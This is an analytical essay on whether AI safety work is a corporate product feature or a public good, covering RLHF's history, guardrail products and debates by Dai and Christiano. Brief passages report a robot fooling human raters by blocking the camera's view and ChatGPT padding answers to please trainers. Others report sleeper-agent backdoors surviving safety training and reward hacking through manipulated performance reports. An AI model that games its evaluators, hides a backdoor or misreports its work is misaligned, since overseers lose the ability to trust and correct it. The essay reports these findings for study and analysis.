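# Is AI safety a corporate concern or a public good? Who pays for it, which problems it covers and who benefits

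## What are the two views, and in what sense can safety be a public good?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems to their users, to other people or to society at large. It includes filters that keep a shop's chatbot from insulting customers, tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and research on controlling systems that do not exist yet. A few companies train the most capable models and do much of the safety work on them. People disagree about whether that work mainly serves sales or mainly protects the public, and the answer affects who should pay for it and which harms will be neglected.

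On one view, what companies call safety is mostly product quality. A business that puts a language model in front of its customers needs the model to follow instructions, refuse embarrassing requests and keep data confidential. Any competent seller would therefore test a model before release, attack it with hostile inputs to find its faults (red-teaming) and monitor it afterwards, whatever the seller believed about catastrophes. Dai writes in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that even alignment, the effort to get a model to behave as its developer, its users or people generally intend, comes down in practice to "building a product that people will pay for". The work may still be worthwhile on this view, but paying customers already give companies a reason to do it, and harms that no customer pays to prevent are likely to get only the resources left over.

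The opposing view starts from those remaining problems. A company that prevents an engineered pandemic cannot charge everyone whose life it saved. Many potential harms from AI fall on people who neither buy nor sell it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less reason to guard against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Safety in this sense is a public good, and a market left alone will supply too little of it. Governments, philanthropists or the companies acting together would have to supply the rest.

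A position between the two is that selling safe products also serves the public. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a forum post from inside Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, distinguishes two kinds of investment. An "alignment tax" is one that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI but to cost it money, on balance, over the next three to twelve months. An "alignment windfall" is one it expects to help with alignment and make money over the same period. The post's best-known example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, making it both less offensive and easier to sell. The hope is that AI companies will one day compete on safety as Volvo did with crumple zones and airbags, though the post concedes that the public does not yet know enough for this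 to work. It also names Elicit's own product as the best windfall available, a claim that deserves some scepticism given the company's interest in it. *AI safety needs startups* calls the market terrible at pricing safety, but still holds that for-profit firms may be the best means of spreading safety measures widely, because the alternatives lack the money and the distribution.

Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, recalled that it had hoped for a "race to the top" when it published a safety policy in September 2023. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is evidence that companies copy one another's policies, but it doesn't show how far they would copy a measure that lost them sales.

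### From the developer to the bystander

An AI model usually reaches its users through several organisations. The developer trains the model and sells access to it, either directly or through a cloud platform, which rents out computing power and also offers models. A deployer, such as a bank, builds the model into its own product, and a user, such as the bank's client, types questions into that product. Money flows back along the same chain. A third party is a person or organisation outside the chain that the system affects but that did not make, deploy or use it. Even within the chain, whoever pays for safety can lose some of the benefits to others. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the model's provider may invest too little because the firms downstream keep part of the gain.

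Suppose the bank's assistant quotes the wrong mortgage rate or shows one client another client's account. This harms the bank, which is the developer's customer, and the people the bank serves. The bank can complain, claim damages or change supplier, so the developer loses revenue.

Now suppose that someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate. The user gets the pictures and the developer gets its subscription fee, while the classmate bears the harm. She isn't a customer, so she can't respond by cancelling a subscription, and the company bears none of her loss unless a lawsuit, a scandal or a law forces it to.

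Large-scale accidents and misuse are different again because they would harm the developer along with everyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes among these risks chemical or biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and AI systems whose sabotage raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both competing firms' profits, so even selfish firms have some reason to be careful. But a firm's profits are a very small part of what a catastrophe would destroy, so a firm that weighs only its profits will take risks that the rest of the world would refuse.

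### Rivalry, exclusion and who pays

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay, as a cinema does by requiring tickets. A sandwich is both, which makes it a private good. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Street lighting, for example, does not dim when another pedestrian walks under it, and nobody can restrict it to ratepayers. A club good is non-rival but excludable, like a film in a half-empty cinema.

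*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. Its international examples of club goods are satellite networks and academic journals, and its examples of public goods are a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. Ocean fish stocks fall in the remaining category because they are rival but open to all.

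Markets can go wrong because of externalities and free riding. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. For example, the price of firewood does not include the cost of rewashing a neighbour's laundry after bonfire smoke blackens it. Free riding is benefiting from a good that others provide without contributing to it. A flatmate who cooks every night in a shared kitchen but never cleans it is free riding, which gives the others less reason to keep cleaning.

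People often confuse free riding with external benefits, but the two problems call for different remedies, as two invented examples show. Suppose a safety study costs 4 million dollars and would save each of ten developers 1 million. Together they would save 10 million, but any one of them that paid alone would lose 3 million, so each would rather free ride by waiting for another to pay. An industry consortium could solve this by sharing the cost. Now suppose the study costs 20 million, and saves each developer 1 million and people outside the industry 50 million. Society would gain 40 million, but the consortium would lose 10 million and would turn the study down however well its members cooperated, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Nobody would have a reason to fund that study unless they acted for the outsiders or a rule made companies answer for the outsiders' losses.

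### Four things that people call safety

Whether "safety" is a public good depends on which thing the word refers to. At least four are in common use.

| What people call safety | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail on one product | Hardly, once it exists | Yes | Club good, or private good if built for one customer |
| Safety knowledge | No | Only until publication | Club good before publication, public good after |
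| Shared testing capacity | Published tests no, staff and computers yes | Depends on the terms of access | Club good or public good |
| Not suffering a catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

A guardrail is a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes certain inputs and outputs. A developer can run the same filter for a thousand deployers and still withhold it from another. If a bank orders a filter that recognises its own confidential project names, the filter is a private good because no other buyer has a use for it. These examples favour the commercial view. But Anthropic also built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and the people those filters protect are mostly not customers. The filters are still excludable, since Anthropic decides which models carry them, but much of their benefit is an externality. Who benefits from a guardrail therefore depends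 largely on what it blocks.

A company that finds a way to detect deception in a model can keep the method to itself, and Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. Once the method is published, any competitor can use it without leaving less of it for the inventor. Blomquist and colleagues expect most advances to spread eventually because researchers in the field often share preprints and code openly, though they add that the computers, money and specialists needed to use those advances remain scarce. The inventor pays the full cost in advance but shares the results with its rivals. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research. It bases this conclusion on the general economics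 of research, not on a count of missing studies.

Testing capacity is only partly a public good. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is a public good once it serves as a public standard, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). Regulators, buyers and researchers all learn from the scores, but whoever paid for the questions receives only a fraction of their social value, which the paper calls α. If a benchmark is worth 10 million dollars to everyone together and α is 0.2, its maker will spend at most 2 million on it. The shortfall grows as models improve, because old questions become too easy and harder ones cost more to write. The people and machines that run tests are not public goods, because an expert who spends the week on one model cannot spend it on another. Governments have begun to share some of this work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began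 with nine countries and the European Commission as members. Its work is a public good when published and a club good when shared only among members.

The remaining kind of safety is the absence of a catastrophe. If no AI system causes a pandemic this decade, a farmer who has never used a computer benefits as fully as the developer's shareholders do, and nobody could exclude him. This is the clearest case of a public good in the field. Blomquist and colleagues separate it from the tools that help bring it about, such as technical standards and institutions, which may themselves be rival or excludable. This distinction explains how the two sides can misunderstand each other when a company uses "safety" to mean a club good that it sells at a profit and a critic uses it to mean a public good that nobody sells.

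### How contributions add up

Public goods also differ in how separate efforts combine, which determines how much damage free riding does. If several developers or countries each contribute some effort, x₁, x₂ and so on, the resulting level of safety might be the sum of the efforts, the largest of them, or the smallest.

Where the total counts, the level of the good is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Climate change mitigation works like this, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues give the example of jointly developing standards for safety assessment, which needs wide participation so that developers do not move to places with laxer rules. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because a standard mainly requires everyone to do the same thing. A common pool of incident reports fits better, because every report adds a little, whoever files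 it. Free riding is at its worst here, because a company that hides its embarrassing incidents still learns from everyone else's, and leaving out its own reports makes the pool only slightly less useful. Since every company can reason this way, the pool may stay nearly empty.

When only the best single effort counts, the level is the largest x. For example, if one country deflects an asteroid, every country is protected. The AI counterpart would be a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Free riding does little harm here as long as one party is willing and able to pay for the whole effort. But the work may not get done if it costs more than any one party would gain from it, or if several large parties each wait for another to start.

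When safety depends on the weakest effort, its level is the smallest x. If five developers hold equally dangerous models and one guards its model badly, a thief will target that one, and the other four will have spent money on security for nothing. Anthropic argues similarly in its policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A developer gains nothing by free riding in the ordinary sense, because doing less lowers the level for itself too. But nobody gains by doing more than the least careful developer either, so each will promise effort only if the rest match it. Anthropic's policy follows this pattern, separating the measures the company will take regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also adds some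 commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also suits a company that has just loosened its unconditional promises, and Anthropic says the situation the argument describes has not yet arisen.

In the pure weakest-effort case, the careless party would gladly improve once it saw the others do so. Real developers may also differ from this case, because one that gains customers by releasing sooner may prefer to stay careless whatever the others do. If so, a promise to match the others' efforts is not enough, and somebody has to enforce a minimum.

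Developers' contributions to solving a safety problem can combine differently at different stages. Finding a method for controlling a powerful system takes only one successful laboratory. Preventing a catastrophe with that method requires every developer of such systems to use it, including the least willing. A generous research budget at the best company could produce the method, but it would not get other developers to adopt it.

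### The public-good case in its own texts

In August 2016, years before chatbots had a mass market, AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, applied this economics to "friendly AI", meaning a safe system far beyond human ability that its makers deploy for the benefit of humanity. Using categories from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, it classed solving the technical problems of giving such a system good values and keeping it under control as a "single best effort" good, like asteroid defence. It therefore expected that some country would make a serious attempt to solve them, provided that no race was on. It was more pessimistic about what Barrett calls mutual restraint, a good that exists only while countries refrain from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Countries would have to refrain from seizing the benefits of the technology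 for themselves, and the fear that a rival would not refrain could start a race, which would also crowd out the technical work. AI Impacts thought the most promising remedy was a taboo like the one that has kept nuclear weapons out of war since 1945, perhaps with a treaty to support it.

Two features of the essay limit what we can learn from it about companies. First, it describes a public good, roughly, as a desirable thing that private companies are likely to undersupply. Markets therefore undersupply public goods by definition, and the claim that needs support is that safety is one. Second, the essay assumes that governments lead the development of AI, though it notes that industry led development when it was written. This matters because a large country may have enough at stake to pay for a best single effort on its own, since its whole population benefits. A company captures a much smaller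 share of the same benefit, so the essay's optimism about technical research needs further argument before it can be applied to companies.

The phrase reached a wider public through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, the third of which took place in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that states must recognise safety as a global public good because these risks are global. Safety here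 therefore means the absence of catastrophe. The signatories do not discuss rivalry or exclusion, and their argument has little bearing on leaked bank records or abusive images.

The signatories proposed that states agree on emergency preparedness, including model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires" that trigger a response. Developers whose models pass certain capability thresholds would have to present a safety case, a documented argument strong enough to persuade the scientific community that the design is safe, and independent auditors would check it. Global funds would pay for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their systems. In the archived text, these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article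 in *Noema* magazine, printed a version that set the target at a third. Either figure implies that the signatories thought the market supplied far less safety research than the world needs, though they did not calculate the shortfall. They also suggested that states might make access to their markets conditional on compliance. This is shrewd, because a government can exclude a reckless developer from its market even though nobody can exclude that developer from the benefits of a safer world.

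Blomquist and colleagues, writing six months later from institutes in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, are more guarded. They compared the Venice statement with three other documents from 2024 and found that each referred to a different good, so AI safety has no single equivalent of clean air in environmental politics. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, by a group of researchers and policy specialists, referred to scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese working report referred to the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included several of these at once.

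Their most serious doubt concerns what they call the safety-capability paradox. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more powerful, and some safety measures work only with powerful models. Better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help an overseer spot trouble, but it may also help an engineer build a riskier system. Publishing such a method makes rivals more capable as well as safer, so even a well-meaning country or company has a reason to keep it secret. The same overlap lets companies present advances in capability as safety work, which critics call safety-washing.

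Other doubts are political. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid their own. Everyone also gets the same version of a public good, but some people can be excluded from deciding what counts as safe and how much growth to give up for it. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where poorer countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries, and warn that countries without AI developers could lose both the early benefits of the technology and a voice in its rules.

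The label might even reduce the amount of safety work, since companies may do less research if they expect to have to give away findings they paid for. How much this matters depends on which work they would drop. The paper lists test protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms among the things companies can share without spreading capability, and alignment research and reliability improvements among those that are hard to separate from capability. Customers also notice reliability. If this division is right, companies have the strongest commercial motive for much of the work that is hardest to give away, and a weaker one for work that anyone could safely share. The pattern isn't exact, since deployers also want tools for detecting harmful content, which can be shared safely.

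## How did safety techniques become product features?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of a safety method that customers came to value, although researchers began work on it without a product in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that many goals are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. If the formula captures the goal only roughly, the robot may learn to collect the reward without scrambling the egg. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to a wider worry that the objectives of AI systems could diverge from human values.

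Both employers presented the result as safety work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced it as a step towards safe AI systems, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* called a person's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour "a crucial part of any safety system".

The method replaces the formula with a person's choices. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. The person watches two clips of its movements, each a second or two long, and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The robot then practises whatever raises its predicted score, and the person compares new clips. If the two clips have total scores r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is

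e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. A reward formula they spent two hours writing by hand produced a less graceful flip. But the method rewarded whatever looked right to the person judging, a weakness that mattered later. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge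 depth, but the general problem remained.

### From robots to customers' prompts

OpenAI sells access to its language models through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive a reply. GPT-3, the model behind it in 2020, had learned to predict the next word on web pages rather than to follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments instead of a story.

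Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to close this gap, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
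2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Four answers give six pairs to compare and nine give 36. A reward model learned from these pairs, much as in the robot experiments.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Without a brake, the third step would push the model towards odd text that happened to exploit errors in the reward model. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from each score. In simplified form, the training maximises

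r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. The penalty grows as the new model strays from the old one, and β sets how much straying costs.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When GPT-3 got a few worked examples to help it follow instructions, contractors still preferred InstructGPT about 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This mattered commercially because a company pays for computing power every time a model answers, and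 smaller models need less of it.

OpenAI chose and instructed the people who gave the preferences, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They also couldn't see what the customer wanted the text for. But a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the models had not just learned one team's taste. InstructGPT also made things up less often. In tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the supplied text, it did so in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

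The gains were smaller where the harm would fall on people other than the customer. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but without that request the advantage disappeared. It did no better on tests of social bias. When researchers told it to be toxic, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. OpenAI warned in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse.

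The study's design partly explains the pattern. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, though they reversed the order in their final evaluations. They had asked contractors to flag "potentially harmful" answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Contractors instead answered narrower questions, including whether a reply would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. These questions were a reasonable way to get consistent ratings, but they measured harm largely by what would embarrass a business.

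Alignment in this study therefore meant agreement with the contractors, with the researchers who wrote their instructions and, indirectly, with OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues note that OpenAI's employees had seeded the waiting list from which it admitted customers, and that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform longer than they would like. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

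In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, after more than a year of trials, and described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed later that year. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI (2022) says it otherwise used the same methods as for InstructGPT. It also reported that ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. This padding was a milder version of the robot's trick with the camera.

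### Why a low alignment tax matters

Training a model towards people's preferences can make it worse at something else. Researchers usually call this lost capability an alignment tax, though Elicit's post used the term for money that a company expects to lose. The first RLHF models that Ouyang and colleagues trained did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including questions about a passage of text and translation from French into English. The researchers then mixed some of GPT-3's original training data back in. This reduced the declines on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on one, though it still lagged on translation and on two tests of reading.

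The training also took little computing. For the largest model, the two stages that adjusted the language model used about 65 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. The smaller figure leaves out experiments and the contractors' wages.

The alignment tax mattered to OpenAI because it expected fewer people to use aligned models if alignment made them worse at tasks people cared about. Ouyang and colleagues extended the point to future systems, since a high tax would give people a reason to prefer a more capable, unaligned model.

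RLHF could spread without legal or moral pressure because it made models more useful to customers. Suppose alignment training gives a customer a benefit b, such as fewer ignored instructions, but reduces the model's capability by an amount worth t to that customer. The customer will choose the aligned model whenever b is greater than t. For InstructGPT, b was large and t was small. The customer's choice does not take into account e, the benefit to everyone else. Take a hypothetical method that makes a model much less willing to help with poisoning, where b is 0, t is 1 and e is 50. Society would gain 49 from its use, but customers would avoid it. Even if t fell to zero, customers would be indifferent, and somebody would still have to pay to develop the method.

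A low alignment tax removes an obstacle to adopting a safety technique but doesn't give developers a reason to adopt it. With RLHF, they had a reason because it made the product better at customers' own tasks.

### Guardrails by the message

RLHF changes the model itself, and the developer usually does it once for all customers. A cloud platform can sell guardrails separately and let each deployer adjust them. OpenAI used both from early on. It promised content filters and monitoring when it made InstructGPT the default. It later launched ChatGPT with a separate moderation filter, which it expected to miss some harmful text and block some harmless text.

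Amazon now sells this kind of protection as Bedrock Guardrails, and Microsoft as Azure AI Content Safety. Suppose a bank runs its assistant on Amazon's Bedrock service and has described investment advice to the guardrail as a denied topic. When a client asks which shares to buy, the input check recognises the topic and returns a refusal that the bank wrote in advance, without sending the question to the model.

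The client then asks about the fee on her account. This question passes the input check, and the model drafts an answer. Before she sees the draft, the output check can block abusive language, mask an account number, and check the answer against the bank's list of fees. If the draft fails, she gets the bank's prepared message instead.

The deployer decides most of this. On Amazon's service it can set the strength of each harm filter separately for questions and answers, list forbidden words, and choose which kinds of personal data to block or mask. Microsoft's service rates text for severity in each category of harm and lets the deployer choose the level at which to reject it. The categories overlap a good deal:

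| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Attempts to override the model's instructions | A filter for prompt attacks | A separate check called Prompt Shields |
| The deployer's own rules | Denied topics and word lists | Custom categories and blocklists |

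Both companies charge mainly by the amount of text they check, and Amazon prices its main kinds of filter separately. An ordinary exchange involves two checks, one of the question and one of the answer. If Amazon's guardrail stops the question, the bank pays for that check but not for an answer from the model. Each additional paid filter adds a little to the cost of every message, so the bank has a reason to buy only the filters that protect itself and its clients.

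This is close to a pure club good. Even when a filter protects an outsider, such as the intended victim of a crime, the deployer chooses the settings and the victim has no say.

### Research as a sales argument

Safety research can help sell a model even if it has not become a feature. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated information sheet from the time of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, presents the company's research to business buyers as protection against risks to their operations.

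One example is Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers harmful behaviour. Anthropic tells buyers that models can be "inadvertently trained" this way and could then leak data, spread misinformation or sabotage systems inside a company. In the original experiments, the researchers planted the triggers deliberately to test whether standard safety training would remove them. That training, which included the kind of reinforcement learning that makes chatbots pleasant to use, often failed. Anthropic left this limit of current safety methods out of the sales version, although it was the result most relevant to anyone worried about future systems.

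Anthropic treats reward hacking in a similar way. A system hacks its reward when it earns the reward without doing the intended job, as the robot did when it pretended to grasp an object. For a business audience, Anthropic describes the danger as a model that puts short-term gains ahead of the company's long-term goals or manipulates reports to hide poor performance. It says buyers can expect "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". It even presents the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which deals with catastrophic risks, as a source of ethical guidelines for the customer's own AI strategy.

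The customer stories have the same emphasis. A manager at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, praises Claude for avoiding distracting, unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Anthropic also reports that DoorDash, a delivery company, used Claude on Amazon's Bedrock to build a customer-service system in eight weeks, and that the model's ability to reduce invented facts and detect abusive language helped.

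A sales document is good evidence of what a company thinks its customers want to hear, but not of why the company did the research, because any sensible sales team would look for commercial uses of research done for other reasons. It does show that a study of deception can bring in business before it has protected anyone, which gives a company a reason to fund such studies even if it cares little about their original purpose.

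### Dai's argument, premise by premise

Dai, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley when she published her essay in 2023, thinks alignment research fits product design too closely to be a coincidence. Her argument has three premises.

- **Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell what they build.** Dai accepts that most people at OpenAI are not there only to get rich. But an organisation's aims differ from those of its staff, and revenue will always be at least one of the aims that shape its decisions.
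- **Training on human preferences suits sales.** Companies have long asked focus groups which version of a product they like, and RLHF asks contractors much the same question. It is also easier to choose values that make a chatbot generally useful than to choose values that would prevent a catastrophe.
- **The training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do.** The people who first worried about catastrophe were worried about capabilities, which remain underneath the polite manner.

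Dai infers from the first two premises that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". All three premises together lead her to doubt that it is well suited to preventing catastrophe. She doesn't ask anyone to stop this work, and she accepts that the methods may help with concrete harms and that a company could in principle serve both purposes.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second fits the InstructGPT study well, since the model improved most at what customers had asked for. But the researchers who scaled up RLHF in 2017 can hardly have designed it to sell chatbots, because they were training simulated robots, and OpenAI did not put an InstructGPT model on its API until January 2021. Selection is a better explanation. Researchers propose many safety methods for many reasons, and companies are quickest to adopt the ones that customers like. This explains the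 coincidence that troubles Dai even if nobody disguised anything. It also makes her worry more general, because selection would work the same way at a company full of sincere people.

The third premise is partly right. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3, yet it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size on a test of common falsehoods, so people can evidently like an answer for reasons other than its truth. But roughly halving the rate of made-up facts in a summary changes more than its tone. Refusals can also matter, even when the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and is refused gains nothing from that knowledge unless he finds a way around the refusal.

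The argument is weakest where it infers that a technique that helps sales won't help prevent a catastrophe. Good brakes help sell cars and also save pedestrians. Whether RLHF would help prevent a particular catastrophe depends on how that catastrophe would happen, not on RLHF's popularity with customers. It is likely to help more where people can tell good answers from bad ones, and less where a system has learned to look good to the people judging it.

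Dai's argument does weaken a different inference, that a bigger safety budget means a bigger benefit for the public. Suppose a developer spends 100 million dollars on safety, but 80 million goes on training it would have paid for anyway to please customers. The public may well benefit from all of it. But only the other 20 million shows any willingness to do more than the market already rewards, and outsiders can't work out that figure from the total. Labelling the whole sum as safety spending makes the company look more public-spirited than it is, even if every project is worthwhile.

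### Did RLHF make AI more dangerous?

Some people who worry about catastrophe object that RLHF made models into useful products, which attracted money and attention that hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

He argues that it is useful to solve simple problems before hard ones. Many researchers had thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, and arguments about how the method would eventually fail were speculative until someone tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also need the same parts. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer that the person could not check alone. Building a basic version also gives researchers the practical skill to build the next one.

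Christiano did not think that RLHF had sped up AI very much. He argued that it had little effect on revenue at the time, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed it eventually. He also thought holding it back was risky, because if models remained awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer and then have to catch up more suddenly.

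ChatGPT, released about two months earlier, made this hard to argue. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that RLHF had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion. Christiano replied that the convenient chat format, easy access and the public's unawareness of how good language models had already become mattered more.

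OpenAI had released two versions of its text-davinci model, and only the later one was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Among the commenters, Christiano considered the difference real but modest, while another had found the earlier version unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Neither comparison was clean. The versions may have differed in their other training data, and the earlier one had already learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it too depended on human feedback.

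The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile replies caused a scandal soon after its launch in February 2023. The critic took Sydney as a sign that without RLHF, a company gets a product too unreliable to sell. If the critic was right, this would be strong evidence for RLHF's commercial importance, but the claim was based on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

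The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than on its cause. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between 200 and 500 billion dollars, which made the extra 10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. The critic thought the harm was greater, because more of this money would go directly towards building such systems. These figures are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share depends on the cause of the effect, which the two sides disputed.

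The critic also argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they were responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that getting a method earlier, and in a different form, has value even when it would have arrived eventually. That is a fair reply to the first half of the argument. For the second, he said that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits, which is correct but leaves the answer open, since nobody in the exchange quantified the benefits. He was close to Dai in not counting an improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment unless someone could name an important failure that it would help to fix.

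## Do customers pay for safety, and for which kind?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told business students at Stanford in 2026 that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and no business wants Claude to invent more facts or give more harmful answers. "It's actually really good for business to be safe", she said (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, similarly says in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that Anthropic's safety research therefore helped it build models that large companies wanted.

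Early in 2026, however, he told a podcast that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that "all this safety stuff we do" made it harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true if customers like some of the safety work and are indifferent to the rest.

### What a safer model is worth to a business

Suppose the bank's assistant holds a million conversations a year and makes a mistake in 1% of them. If each mistake costs the bank $10 in refunds and staff time, the total is $100,000 a year. A model that made half as many mistakes would be worth up to $50,000 a year more to the bank. The bank can check the seller's claim before it buys by putting 10,000 old questions to both models. It should find about 100 mistakes from the current model and 50 from the new one.

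The bank would learn almost nothing about a rare disaster from the same trial. If a model discloses a client's whole file once in ten million conversations, a trial of 10,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it. The bank has good reason to fear such a leak, since it would have to compensate the client and explain the leak to the press. But it has to choose a supplier based on reputation, an outside audit or the supplier's word.

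Kahn reported that many businesses believe Claude is harder than its rivals to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that customers had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. The pressure came especially from finance and health care, where leaks are expensive. Johnston's account is direct testimony that security won Anthropic business, although his job is to make such partnerships work.

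Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, said customers trust Claude because it rarely makes things up and does what they ask. Anthropic's executives treat this reliability as inseparable from safety, though most buyers would probably call it quality.

### Why firms say they switch

Surveys of buyers test the claim more widely, though investors in AI companies paid for several of them. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers in 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, quotes its finding that organisations moving to a new language model most often cited security and safety as a reason. The following summer, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and funded start-ups. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, performance now ranked far ahead of security.

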